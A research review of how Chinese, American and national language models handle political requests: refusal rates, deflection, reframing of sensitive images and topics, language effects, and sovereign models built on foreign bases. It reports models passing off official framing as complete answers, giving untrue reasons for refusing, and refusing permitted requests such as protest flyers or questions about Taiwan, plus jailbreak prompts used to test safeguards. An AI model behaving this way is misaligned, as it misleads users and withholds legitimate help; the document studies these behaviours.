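| Average of four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | +14.5 points |

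Doubao refused most requests regardless of country, while the other three Chinese models refused about one in nine requests about foreign countries. The four models' average refusal rate for foreign countries, 24.0 percent, therefore describes none of them well.

This is strong evidence that the Chinese models treat China differently, because the rest of the request stayed the same. But all the foreign countries were democracies, so the test can't show whether the models would be equally reluctant to help with a petition in Vietnam or Russia, where petitioning could also be risky.

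### Organising and opinion

In 2013, the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that censors on Chinese social media often left criticism of the government alone but removed posts that could help people act together. Liu and colleagues tested whether chatbots follow a similar pattern. Half of their requests were for help organising something, such as a petition, a strike or a public meeting. The other half were for help with research or writing that one person could do alone. In each half, some requests supported a government policy and others opposed it.

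The Chinese models refused 59.7 percent of the requests about organising and 32.6 percent of those about expressing an opinion. Support for the government did not remove the difference:

| Request | Supports the government | Opposes the government |
|---|---|---|
| Express an opinion | 23.6% refused | 41.7% refused |
| Organise other people | 53.7% refused | 65.7% refused |

The models refused to help organise support for the government more often than they refused to help one person criticise it. A filter that screened only for hostility to the government would produce the opposite result. The models also weren't avoiding group activities in general, because organising added only 8 points to refusals for non-political activities such as a library book drive. The pattern comes from three of the four models, since DeepSeek refused to help with opinions and with organising at almost the same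 rate.

The models are also stricter than the censors in the 2013 study. They refused about 42 percent of the requests to express opposition, even though these involved no organising. To test whether the models could distinguish criticism from organising, Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the requests instead of helping with them. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi correctly identified criticism without organising 95 percent of the time. Doubao usually refused even to classify requests about organising in China.

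At least three of the models can therefore make a distinction that they don't consistently apply when they refuse. One likely reason is that a forbidden answer can do serious harm to a Chinese company. When the researchers reworded refused requests, the models that refuse most often were not necessarily the hardest to get around.

### Comparisons with American models and between languages

It is less clear that Chinese models are stricter than American ones specifically about politics. Liu and colleagues tested this with 58 harmful political requests, on subjects such as manipulating elections, and 58 non-political ones of similar severity, such as requests for help with cybercrime. Many developers would want their models to refuse both kinds. The Chinese models refused 88.8 percent of the political requests and all of the others. The American models refused 64.7 and 94.3 percent. The gap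 between the two groups was therefore larger for political requests by

(88.8 − 64.7) − (100 − 94.3) = 24.1 − 5.7 = 18.4 percentage points

With only eight models, this could easily be chance. There are 70 ways to divide eight models into two groups of four, and about 17 of them produce a difference at least this large (p = 0.243). The result also disappeared when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini. The Chinese models had already reached 100 percent on the non-political requests, so the figures could not show any further caution about those requests.

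American models also refuse more when China is named. In the country test, they refused 22.9 percent of requests about China, none about foreign democracies and 0.3 percent about invented places. They may have learned that political activity in China can endanger the person who asks, or picked up the association from their training text in some other way. A model can therefore treat China as a special case even if its developer doesn't have to satisfy a Chinese regulator.

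Liu and colleagues repeated the country test in Chinese with the four Chinese models. Organising raised refusals by about as much as before, but the difference in refusals between China and foreign countries fell from 62 points to 18. One reason is that the models deflected more. In 23 percent of their political answers, compared with 2 percent in English, they gave heavily qualified or partial help without openly refusing. When the researchers counted these answers as failures to help, the difference rose to 32 points. That is about half the English figure, so deflection explains only part of the change. These results are also preliminary, because they rely on AI reviewers whose disagreements had not yet been resolved.

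Answers in Chinese can include fewer open refusals without being more independent. The US standards agency NIST found that another model's answers, those of Kimi K2 Thinking, agreed with about 26 percent of a set of Communist Party talking points in Chinese but only 7 percent in English. The share was very low in Spanish and Arabic.

### From refusal to reframing

A model can also stop refusing and give the official version instead. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, measured the two behaviours separately in nine open-weight models that can interpret images. Seven were Chinese, one was from Mistral and one was from Meta. In most tests, the researchers asked a model to describe one of 200 pictures on subjects such as the Hong Kong protests, Xinjiang and Taiwan. In others, they named a person or event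 without showing a picture.

Claude Opus 4.7 assessed all 21,708 answers, and GPT-5.5 assessed them again as a check. An answer counted as reframed if it favoured the official account over the documented facts. About three quarters of the reframed answers replaced something sensitive with something harmless. One described a column of tanks in Beijing as a military parade, and another called a detention facility a vocational training centre.

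Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, reframing increased while refusals mostly declined:

| Model | Refused | Reframed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.6% | 33.0% |

Users who get a refusal can at least tell that they need to look elsewhere, while a reframed answer looks complete. A keyword search for refusals found only 4.6 percent of the reframed answers, so researchers relying on such a search could mistakenly report that Qwen had become more open.

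Four models are too few for a reliable statistical test of the trend, and they differ in size and, in one case, architecture. The newer models also wrote answers about four times as long, which gave them more room to include an official phrase. But Frank's small test of Qwen's text answers pointed in the same direction, which makes the trend more credible.

A small model may also call a row of tanks a parade because it doesn't recognise the photograph. Tests that name the subject instead of showing a picture avoid this problem. For the same 52 subjects, the nine models reframed 36.5 percent of their answers in these tests and 9.8 percent when they saw only a picture. Most of the reframing therefore seems to come from what the models learned from text.

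The judges probably missed many cases. In a sample of 200 answers, Claude flagged only 44 percent of those that at least two of the three human experts considered reframed. The experts also disagreed with each other fairly often, since deciding whether an answer favours a government takes some judgement.

Chinese models reframed 12.9 percent of their answers, compared with 4.0 percent for the other two models, but the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing several hypotheses. Language had a clearer effect, with reframing rising from 5.9 percent in English to 16.0 percent in Chinese. The increase appeared in every model, including those from Mistral and Meta.

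The German company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI on a larger set of 967 sensitive topics. The models gave balanced answers in only 17 to 41 percent of cases, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026). Otherwise they repeated official doctrine, deflected or refused, so a count of refusals alone would miss some of the unbalanced answers.

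### Answers about other countries

Political training can also affect answers to questions that don't mention China. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from CEIAS, a research institute in Slovakia, tested four Chinese models with 40 questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan. The questions ranged from national cuisine to human rights. Claude then scored how far each answer shifted from the country in question to China.

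When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 began with a sentence about Australia and then described how China upholds peaceful development under the Communist Party's leadership. On politically sensitive topics, Kimi switched to official Chinese messages in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek V3.2 in about a quarter. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and Zhipu's GLM-5 switched much less often. All four models gave normal answers to most questions about food, geography and education.

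How often the models shifted to discussing China depended more on the topic than on the country in the question. When asked about the treatment of political opposition, Kimi shifted substantially to China in 69 percent of its answers and DeepSeek in 19 percent, whether or not the country was friendly to Beijing. Every model did this often when asked about a country's policy on Taiwan, from 42 percent of answers for GLM to 86 percent for Qwen. Questions about Taiwan itself were a special case even on everyday subjects. When asked about its national cuisine, Qwen first stated that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China.

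The language of the question also made a large difference. On the ten most affected topics, the average rate rose from 24 percent in English to 59 percent in Chinese. GLM's rate rose from 8 to 62 percent, while Qwen's stayed at about 14 percent in both languages.

CEIAS did not ask about China itself, so its test could not detect special treatment of China. Its results are compatible with those of Liu and colleagues, who found that the country mattered a great deal, if the models' limits are strictest for China but sometimes affect answers about other places.

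The size of this wider effect is uncertain. The tests ran through OpenRouter, a service that passes questions to companies hosting the models, and those companies may add system prompts or use altered versions of the models. Each model answered each question only once per language. The study is therefore better evidence of what OpenRouter users might have seen in April 2026 than of what is in the models' weights.

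### What would show that regulation is the cause

CEIAS considers China's AI rules the likely cause of these answers, and Pan and Xu also favour regulation as an explanation for their results. This is reasonable, because the rules require companies to restrict political content and test their models for it. But none of these studies can separate the effect of the rules from the other differences between developers.

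The country test shows that a model answers differently when the subject is China, but not how it learned to do so. The cause could be training aimed at passing official tests, state media in the training data, or a company's own caution. Comparisons between Chinese and American models also can't separate the effects of law from those of data, customers and engineering. The Qwen series doesn't allow a comparison from before and after China's chatbot rules, because they were already in force when Alibaba released the first of the four models.

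A model can meet Chinese requirements even if Chinese regulation did not shape it. In *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations*, Cui, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models 2,303 questions in Chinese and assessed the answers against China's content rules. Claude 4.5 complied in 98.3 percent of answers and GPT-5.1 in 95.7 percent, compared with 98.0 percent for Qwen3 and 91.6 percent for GLM-4.7. Many of the questions were about subjects such as discrimination, on which American developers have similar rules. The gap between Chinese and foreign models was widest on core socialist values and the Chinese constitution, so those subjects are the best place to look for an effect of regulation.

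Pan and Xu make one comparison over time. Of their four Chinese models, ChatGLM had the fewest refusals and was the only one from before the rules took effect in August 2023. This is consistent with regulation increasing refusals, but ChatGLM also had academic origins, and one model isn't enough to tell which difference mattered.

The regulator's own reports, if accurate, are more direct evidence that enforcement changes what companies do. During a 2025 enforcement campaign, the regulator announced that Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had become better at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content. The reports don't show how much of the refusal, deflection and reframing in current models results from enforcement.

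Company records could answer that question. A developer could compare saved versions of a model from before and after it prepared for its government filing, using the same questions each time. It would also need a similar model that never went through the process, to allow for other changes over the same period:

effect of filing = (filed model after − filed model before) − (other model after − other model before)

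where each term is the share of questions that the model refuses, deflects or reframes. A suitable second model could exist, because China's rules exempt models that companies don't offer to the mainland public. The training examples and any instructions from officials would then help show whether the company made the changes because of the rules or for its own reasons.

Outsiders could run a weaker version of this test by saving models' answers on many subjects now and asking the same questions again after regulators prohibit a new subject. If answers changed only on that subject, and only in models that need a filing, general caution and older training data would be poor explanations for the change.

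## How political answers differ between models from different countries

Chinese models treat China as a special case, and American models do too, to a lesser degree. Researchers therefore have to give the same requests to models from several countries to find out how much the developer's country matters. They have no standard way of doing this, and some of their results disagree because their methods differ.

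### Four ways to compare models

One method is to give a model multiple-choice questions from an opinion survey and check which country's respondents its answers match best. The survey responses provide a clear benchmark, but public opinion can differ from the government's position. For example, a close match with Russian responses would not prove that a model repeats the Russian government's position.

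Multiple-choice questions can also produce a preference that the model doesn't really have. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, wrote short scenarios in which two countries clash, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked models which country had acted more justifiably. They read the answer from the probabilities of the letters A and B:

favourability = ln(P(country's letter) / P(other country's letter))

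A score of zero is neutral, and +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in the country's favour. They also asked which country had acted less justifiably, since a model with a real preference should then pick the other country. Only 31 of the 79 scenarios passed this check in at least 70 percent of model-language combinations. Some models also hardly ever answer with a letter. In English, the chat version of Mistral 7B gave A and B a combined probability of only 9 percent, so its score is based on replies it would rarely give.

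Studies that use paired prompts change one detail and compare the two answers. Some change the language, but translation may also change the tone, and several teams relied on machine translation. Others swap the countries' roles. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) described hypothetical violations of international law to seven models, swapped the aggressor and the victim, and scored the unequal treatment from 0 to 15. Rewording only a prompt's opening sentence also changed the answers considerably, so the study used invented countries and pairs without a recent conflict, such as France and Germany, as a baseline. Swaps work less well with real history, because the model may recognise the event. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025) found that models sometimes noticed the inconsistency when the countries' labels were swapped.

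The other two methods are closer to how people ordinarily use models. Researchers can ask a model to describe a politician and rate how favourable the description is, but an accurate account of a dictator may look hostile, so the rating is only informative when compared with those of other models. They can also ask a model to write criticism and count the refusals. Counting refusals misses slanted answers and can't show whether the model refused for political reasons or to protect the user.

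Researchers usually have another language model grade the thousands of answers that such tests produce, and that model may have a slant of its own. To check for this, Abboud and colleagues used a second judge, the Chinese model GLM-4.7, alongside Claude. GLM-4.7 gave scores 1.5 to 2.2 points higher than Claude did, but it ranked the seven models in nearly the same order. Hiding the countries' names from Claude also changed little. Comparisons between models therefore seem more reliable than absolute scores, at least when the judge isn't grading its own answers.

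### How models describe political figures

In the broadest comparison, *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues asked 19 models about 3,991 politically relevant people, from heads of state to activists. They questioned the models in up to six languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. Six of the models were American, four Chinese and three Russian, and the others came from France, Germany, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. *npj Artificial Intelligence* published the study in January 2026, but the models date from 2024.

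The researchers first asked a model simply to describe a person such as Edward Snowden, who leaked documents about American surveillance. In a new conversation, they showed the same model its description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, from "very negative" to "very positive". They had tagged each person with political positions, such as support for or opposition to the European Union, and they averaged the ratings for each of the 61 tags.

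Western models described people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups more favourably than the other models did, while models from Arab countries described them less favourably. Chinese models described critics of China particularly unfavourably. The gaps were largest between Chinese models answering in Chinese and American models answering in English. The American models described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably, while the Chinese models described Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more favourably. This comparison changes both the developer and the language, so it can't separate their effects.

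Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini favoured progressive figures much more than xAI's Grok did, and Alibaba's model was friendlier to supporters of the United States and Europe than Baidu's was. The researchers suggest that Baidu builds mainly for the Chinese market while Alibaba wants to compete abroad. If so, a company's customers as well as its government can influence its model.

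One weakness of the ratings is that each model rated its own writing. A model that habitually flatters a leader may rate its own flattering description as neutral, which would hide some of the difference between models. The scores are also relative, because Buyl and colleagues subtracted the averages and chose not to define a neutral position. A model that is "less favourable" to human rights activists than others may therefore still describe them warmly. Despite the study's title, the researchers did not try to identify what caused the differences.

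### Differences that follow the developer's country

The effect of the developer's country is clearest in models' answers about China. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models about 24 political issues. Only DeepSeek took China's side on all five questions about the country, which covered minorities, Xinjiang, Tibet, the South China Sea and artificial islands.

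The same test shows that a single answer can be misleading. DeepSeek answered that Crimea belongs to Ukraine. Only Mistral 7B said it belongs to Russia, although France does not recognise the annexation. Mistral 7B was the least stable of the nine models and changed its stance on 19 issues when the researchers varied their prompts. Its answer on Crimea therefore probably reflects the weakness of a small model rather than anyone's policy.

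Abboud and colleagues also found special treatment of China, but only in two Qwen models, which are made by Alibaba. These models treated rival countries more unequally when one of the countries was China, by 1.6 and 2.4 points. The increase was at most 0.55 points for the other five models, including one from the Chinese company MiniMax. The Qwen models often dismissed a scenario as false when one country was the aggressor but accepted it when the roles were reversed.

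Post-training seems to produce much of this effect. Bladon and Bent compared seven models before and after it. Qwen 2.5 started neutral on China, at −0.15, and ended at +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. Six of the seven models moved in the direction expected from their developer's country, Chinese models towards China and Western ones away from it. But that count could be chance (p = 0.125), and only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. The title's claim that humans and not data cause the bias is too strong, because a model may have a leaning before post-training that a choice between two letters doesn't reveal. Waight and colleagues also changed Llama's answers by adding scripted news in pretraining.

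A developer's country matters much less when a request doesn't touch on an official position. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 American and 12 Chinese models with requests for help in gaining power or taking it from someone else, such as winning a promotion that would displace a superior. The study varied the nationalities of the user and of the person or group who would lose out. Both the American and the Chinese models were slightly more willing to help someone take power from the American side than from the Chinese side, whereas loyalty to their developers' countries would have made them lean in opposite directions. The refusal rates for the two sides differed by at most 1.7 percentage points.

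### Differences that follow the language of the prompt

Language can change an answer even when the model stays the same. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, asked three recent American models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to rate 20 statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages. Half of the statements took Russia's side and half took Ukraine's. The measure was

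balance = average agreement with pro-Russian statements − average agreement with pro-Ukrainian statements

on a scale from −100 to 100. The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but by different amounts:

| Language of the prompt | Balance |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian | −70.5 |
| Swedish | −53.9 |
| Russian | −45.0 |
| Mandarin Chinese | −42.7 |
| Sango (Central African Republic) | −27.3 |

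The pattern resembles real political divisions. Countries whose languages produced answers more favourable to Russia tended to have publics that viewed Russia more favourably (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries) and to give Ukraine less aid relative to GDP (−0.71 across 41 donors). Chupilkin suggests that wartime propaganda may have entered the training data, but did not examine it. Russian propaganda alone would not explain why answers in Mandarin leaned further towards Russia than answers in Russian. The score for Sango may instead result from the model's poor grasp of the language. A model that understands a language poorly may give middling ratings to every statement, which moves the balance towards zero and looks like sympathy for Russia.

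Alali and colleagues compared several ways of changing a model's stance, including presenting opposing arguments, and found that changing the language worked best. In disputes between countries with different languages, models tended to support the side whose language the researchers used.

Other tests found no such pattern. Bladon and Bent's seven chat models did not consistently become more favourable to China in Chinese, and Qwen became less so. The clearest shift was in Mistral 7B, whose score for France rose from −1.46 in English to +0.45 in French. But the total probability it gave to the two answer letters also rose, from 9 to 60 percent, so the English score is much less reliable than the French one. Martorell and colleagues tested eight languages and found that individual models refused far more often in some than in others, but these languages varied by model, and the differences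 largely cancelled out across models. Language therefore seems to push many models in the same direction mainly when its speakers share a view of the subject. The requests in Martorell and colleagues' test were about promotions and licences, on which speakers of a language have no such shared view.

### Requests to criticise repressive governments

A model's answer can depend on which country the question is about, even when the developer has no connection with that country. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models, eight of them American. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, and Meta funds it through a trust. In March 2026, the Board asked the models, in English and from an Australian internet address, to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places.

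Five of these places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The models refused 34 percent of requests about this group, compared with 14 percent of requests about Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 59 percent of requests about the first group and 16 percent about the second. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused 30 percent about the first group and none about the second. Grok 4 Fast never refused. The Board's report gives inconsistent figures for the Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI models, so these are not safe to compare.

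Models' explanations for refusing were often untrue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every request for a flyer against Xi Jinping, and sometimes said that it doesn't make such material about any political leader. But it made all five flyers the Board requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Google's Gemini 3 Pro declined to criticise the King of Thailand, saying this would violate laws against insulting the monarchy, although those laws did not apply to a user in Australia.

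The Board warns that such refusals extend repressive laws into free countries, and gives the example of people in Brisbane, Australia, who want to protest against China. However, its flyer prompt always set the protest in the country concerned. Someone who hands out flyers against the king in Bangkok risks prison, so there is a reason for caution that wouldn't apply in Brisbane. The models did refuse flyers more often than limericks. A fairer test of the Board's claim would set the protest in Australia.

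Taiwan doesn't fit either explanation. It protects political speech, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5 percent of the requests about it, compared with 7.5 percent for the other four free countries. The model may have learned to avoid Taiwan because the island's status is contested, or because much of the text about it comes from people who have to be careful about what they say.

These results suggest that state influence is not limited to national models. Claude and Llama are not Saudi or Thai national models, yet both are less useful to critics of those governments. The audit of 37 countries suggests that state media in the training data may be one cause. A model can also learn from news reports that criticism is dangerous, or from its developer that it should respect local law, and the Board could not tell which of these happened. This influence gives a government much less control than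 owning a model would. Saudi officials can't choose what Llama writes about the crown prince, and Grok's results show that a developer can avoid the effect.

Owning or regulating the developer seems to matter more for opinions. The Board also asked models whether leaders were doing a good job and whether people should support or protest against them. Models declined these questions equally often for both groups of countries. DeepSeek-V3 favoured the Chinese authorities in all of the 60 answers it gave, while Grok 4 Fast favoured them in 2 percent of its 60.

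### How much is general caution

Some models refuse many requests whatever the subject. In the test by Martorell and colleagues, average refusal rates ranged from 1.3 to 35.2 percent. The models that refused most often when a user wanted power also tended to refuse most often in a comparison set where nobody gained or lost power. Researchers can therefore learn little about politics from a model's refusal rate on political requests unless they compare it with the same model's rate on other subjects.

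Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, concluded that country context has no effect on refusals. They tested seven models with 3,600 political prompts. Half came from tweets that X had removed under its own rules or at a government's request. The other half were questions sensitive in China that a language model had rewritten to fit six countries. The American Llama 3.1 8B refused 63 percent of the prompts, the Chinese Qwen 2.5 32B refused 39 percent and the French Mixtral refused 20 percent, so refusal rates did not follow the developer's country in any simple way.

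The paper's own analysis contradicts its broader conclusion. The models refused most often when the prompt concerned China or Russia and least often when it concerned the United States or France, and these differences were statistically significant. The data support the narrower finding that a model that refuses often for one country also refuses often for the others. The differences between countries are hard to interpret, because a rewritten question about France may be less provocative than the original about China. Another limitation is that GPT-4o judged all the answers, including its own.

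The study's measure of censorship has a problem too. The researchers replaced each prompt with a neutral request to discuss its topic and counted refusals as censorship. Llama 3.1 8B scored 26.7 percent, one of their main examples of a model that censors. But 87 percent of its replies were irrelevant or nonsensical, and the formula leaves those out:

complete refusals / (complete refusals + partial refusals + answers) = 3.45 / (3.45 + 0.31 + 9.14) = 26.7%

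Only 3.45 percent of all its replies were complete refusals.

The results of these comparisons are more consistent when refusals and opinions are considered separately. How often a model refuses depends mainly on how cautious its developer made it, and many models refuse more often when the prompt names a repressive state. The language of the prompt can shift a model's opinion on disputes that divide speakers of that language from other people. The effect of the developer's country is strongest in what some Chinese models say about China. There is much less evidence for other countries. Buyl and colleagues tested only three Russian models and two from Arab countries, and most of the later comparisons included no models from either group.

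### Whether national models serve their own users better

Governments also promise that a national model will understand its users better than a foreign one. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, tested this with ten models from 2024. They used multiple-choice questions from sources such as citizenship tests and school exams, in six languages. These are the shares of correct answers in the language closest to each developer's home market:

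| Model | Language | Correct | GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B (China) | Chinese | 85% | 82% | 46% |
| Mistral-123B (France) | French | 95% | 98% | 82% |
| HyperClovaX (South Korea) | Korean | 72% | 88% | 38% |
| Exaone 3 7.8B (South Korea) | Korean | 45% | 88% | 38% |
| Typhoon-Llama3-8B (Thailand) | Thai | 46% | 73% | 47% |
| Nordic-Llama3-8B (Sweden) | Norwegian | 61% | 95% | 62% |

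Only Qwen beat GPT-4o in its home language. GPT-4o is probably far larger than most of these models, so the last column is a fairer comparison for the small ones. Exaone did better than Llama 3 8B in Korean. The Thai and Swedish models, which their developers built by further training Llama 3 8B, did slightly worse than the original. The Swedish model's result is weaker evidence against it because the test was in Norwegian, not Swedish.

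Fifteen native speakers also rated answers to questions about local manners, food and taboos, without knowing which model wrote each answer. GPT-4o scored 4.8 out of 5 for cultural fit in Korean, ahead of HyperClovaX with 4.3. With so few raters, small gaps are weak evidence of a real difference. A high score on these questions also doesn't show how a model handles a territorial dispute.

The local models did worse on safety. Chae and colleagues combined ten harmful requests with 75 prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Llama 3 8B gave a harmful answer 15.6 percent of the time, and its Thai and Swedish versions did so two to three times as often. Native speakers found the Thai version much more fluent than the original Llama (a score of 3 versus 1). The extra training improved the model's Thai but weakened its safeguards, and it didn't teach the model more about Thailand.

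## What carries over when a country builds on a foreign model

Government-backed projects build on an existing model slightly more often than they train one from scratch. The Thai and Swedish developers, for example, built on Llama. In January 2026, CNAS's Sovereign AI Index listed 50 language model projects outside the United States and China, 40 of which disclosed their method. Of those 40, 17 trained a model from scratch, 19 built on an existing open-weight model, and four did both. Index co-author Pablo Chavez breaks down the figures in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*.

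### Which base models countries choose

The 23 projects that used an existing model named 36 base models in all, because some used several. Five families account for 35 of them:

| Base model | Developer | Uses | Share of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Meta (United States) | 14 | 39% |
| Mistral and Mixtral | Mistral (France) | 7 | 19% |
| Gemma | Google (United States) | 6 | 17% |
| Qwen | Alibaba (China) | 5 | 14% |
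| Whisper (speech recognition) | OpenAI (United States) | 3 | 8% |

All five uses of Qwen in the index date from 2025. The index lists one under 2023, when Singapore's SEA-LION project launched, but the project released its Qwen version only in late 2025. The other four appeared one per quarter that year, so Chinese models' share probably rose from zero to 14 percent within a year. By mid-2026, CNAS found models built on Chinese ones in six countries: Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan. Kazakhstan's AlemLLM reportedly uses an unreleased model from the Chinese company 01.AI.

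CNAS counted 14 projects built on Llama in both January and June. Meta has declined to release the weights of a newer model, Muse Spark, and Chavez sees signs that Alibaba may also become less open. CNAS says about 40 percent of all projects were trained from scratch, but its own counts, 21 of about 63, put the share at about a third.

Whatever a project inherits can also spread to systems built on its model. Of the 50 projects, 37 had released their weights in some form and six more planned to, so a hospital or ministry may build on a national model without knowing which company trained the model it was based on.

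### What the new developer inherits

Further training starts from the parameters that the first developer left behind and adjusts them. The formula for preference training given earlier for Apertus shows what happens to a subject that the new examples don't cover. For two possible answers a and b, it implies

ln(p(a) / p(b)) = ln(p₀(a) / p₀(b)) + (R(a) − R(b)) / β

The first term on the right is the old model's preference, and the second is what the new training adds. Suppose the old model prefers a pro-China answer by 18 to 1, as the chat version of Qwen 2.5 did in the test by Bladon and Bent. If the new developer scores both answers equally, the second term is zero and the odds stay at 18 to 1. To make the odds even with β at 0.1, the developer would have to score the other answer 0.29 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula simplifies real training, where all subjects share the same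 parameters and training on one can change the model's answers on another. The Thai version of Llama, for example, lost some of its safeguards although nobody had tried to remove them.

A model's knowledge and the gaps in it come mostly from pretraining, and a small amount of local text can fill only some of those gaps. Refusals and political framing come largely from post-training, so a developer who starts from a pretrained version should inherit less of both than one who starts from the finished chat model. However, the label "base" is not always reliable. The GLM-4 version that Zhipu released as a base model behaved so unlike the other six base models in Bladon and Bent's test that the researchers suspect it had already been trained on chat-style examples.

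An inherited leaning can also affect countries differently. Qwen's chat version favoured China over Japan by about 80 to 1 (4.39 on a logarithmic scale), but over Indonesia by only about 2 to 1 (0.78). A Japanese developer building on Qwen therefore has more to correct than an Indonesian one. These figures come from a small model forced to choose between two letters, so the difference between the two countries is more informative than the exact odds.

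A model can inherit political limits from another model without inheriting its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's answers. DeepSeek trained Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on answers from R1, so the resulting model has an American base and Chinese training examples. A register of base models would list it under Llama. As described earlier, tests of DeepSeek's smaller distilled models have found different amounts of censorship, so distillation doesn't pass on political limits uniformly.

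Service-level filters don't carry over, because they run on the original provider's servers. *Relative Bias* (2025) tested R1 with 100 questions on sensitive Chinese topics, both on DeepSeek's own service and on a copy hosted by Amazon. Answers from DeepSeek's service differed from those of comparison models in all ten subject areas, while the Amazon copy's answers did not differ from them. Naseh and colleagues did find censorship in R1's weights, but they searched for questions that triggered it. *Relative Bias* could have missed it because an average over 100 general questions can hide a limited number of stock answers. A developer who downloads R1 should therefore expect some restrictions, but fewer than on DeepSeek's website.

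### SEA-LION and the first K2 Think

AI Singapore, the national programme that develops SEA-LION, released a version built on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B in November 2025. TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) reports that Alibaba provided technical support, while AI Singapore supplied regional data and evaluated the model. The headline overstates the change. According to GovInsider's *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI*, SEA-LION also has versions built on Gemma, the Swiss Apertus and Meta's Llama.

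Alibaba Cloud says the new training used more than 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text, which is large by regional standards but only about 0.3 percent of the 36 trillion tokens used to train Qwen3. According to the model card for a later version, AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, AI Singapore did only post-training, in English and Southeast Asian languages, and kept Alibaba's tokenizer. The card also lists abilities that Alibaba had already trained into Qwen3.6, such as retaining earlier reasoning in a conversation. AI Singapore therefore seems to have started from the finished chat model, which would include any political training Alibaba had given it.

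The published results are mainly about language. The Qwen version led a Southeast Asian leaderboard among open models below 200 billion parameters, and a version built on Gemma 3 came first for Tamil and Filipino, according to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore*. Neither ranking shows how the models describe the South China Sea, where China's claims overlap with those of several countries SEA-LION serves. AI Singapore is in a good position to test this because it has adapted several base models for the same region. If the Qwen and Gemma versions had similar regional training but described the dispute differently, the base model would be the most likely reason.

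A model trained without a foreign base can also be slanted. AI Singapore trained an early version of SEA-LION from scratch. When Context, a news site of the Thomson Reuters Foundation, asked it about Indonesia's former president Suharto, it mostly described his achievements, while Llama 2 and GPT-4 mentioned his human rights record. One answer is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the evidence that regional text can leave out what a restricted press does not report.

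The first version of K2 Think, from Abu Dhabi, probably inherited less from its Chinese base, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Its developers started from the 32-billion-parameter pretrained model and trained it mainly to reason about mathematics, code and science. If the pretrained model resembled the small one that Bladon and Bent tested, it had no strong preference for China, though it would still have had any gaps in Alibaba's training text.

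### South Korea's dispute over "from scratch"

South Korea tried to rule out inheritance altogether. Its science ministry runs a competition in which teams receive chips and data to build a national model. According to Digital Today's *'From scratch' debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project*, the rules require each team to do everything itself, from design to pretraining, and exclude fine-tuned versions of foreign models.

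In early January 2026, critics compared the parameters of an entry from Naver Cloud, part of the country's largest search company, with those of Qwen. *Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models*, in The Asia Business Daily, reports that the similarity was high in the vision encoder, the component that turns images into numbers for the language model. Two encoders that start from different random numbers should have a cosine similarity near zero, so a high value is strong evidence of copying. Naver's technical report had disclosed that it used existing open encoders, and the company said it could replace the disputed one with its own.

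On 15 January the ministry eliminated Naver, although its score was high enough to advance. In the briefing transcript in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026), Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said that teams could use open-source designs and even external encoders, but that Naver had used the weights "as-is" without training them. The Asia Business Daily reported that, to qualify, teams had to reset borrowed parameters and train them again.

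Critics such as Kyung-jeon Lee, a professor at Kyung Hee University, wanted a different test. Lee told Digital Today that what matters is the right to modify and operate a model independently, which an open licence can provide without training from scratch. This is a good argument if the fear is that a supplier will cut off access, since nobody can recall weights that a country has already downloaded, but it is weaker if the fear is about what the weights contain.

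The ministry's rule is also a poor guide to whether a model has absorbed foreign values. Naver's borrowed vision encoder was an unlikely source of political slant, because it carries information about shapes and objects, and a model's political framing seems to come mostly from text. A model that started from random weights but was trained on answers written by Qwen could satisfy the rule and absorb much more slant.

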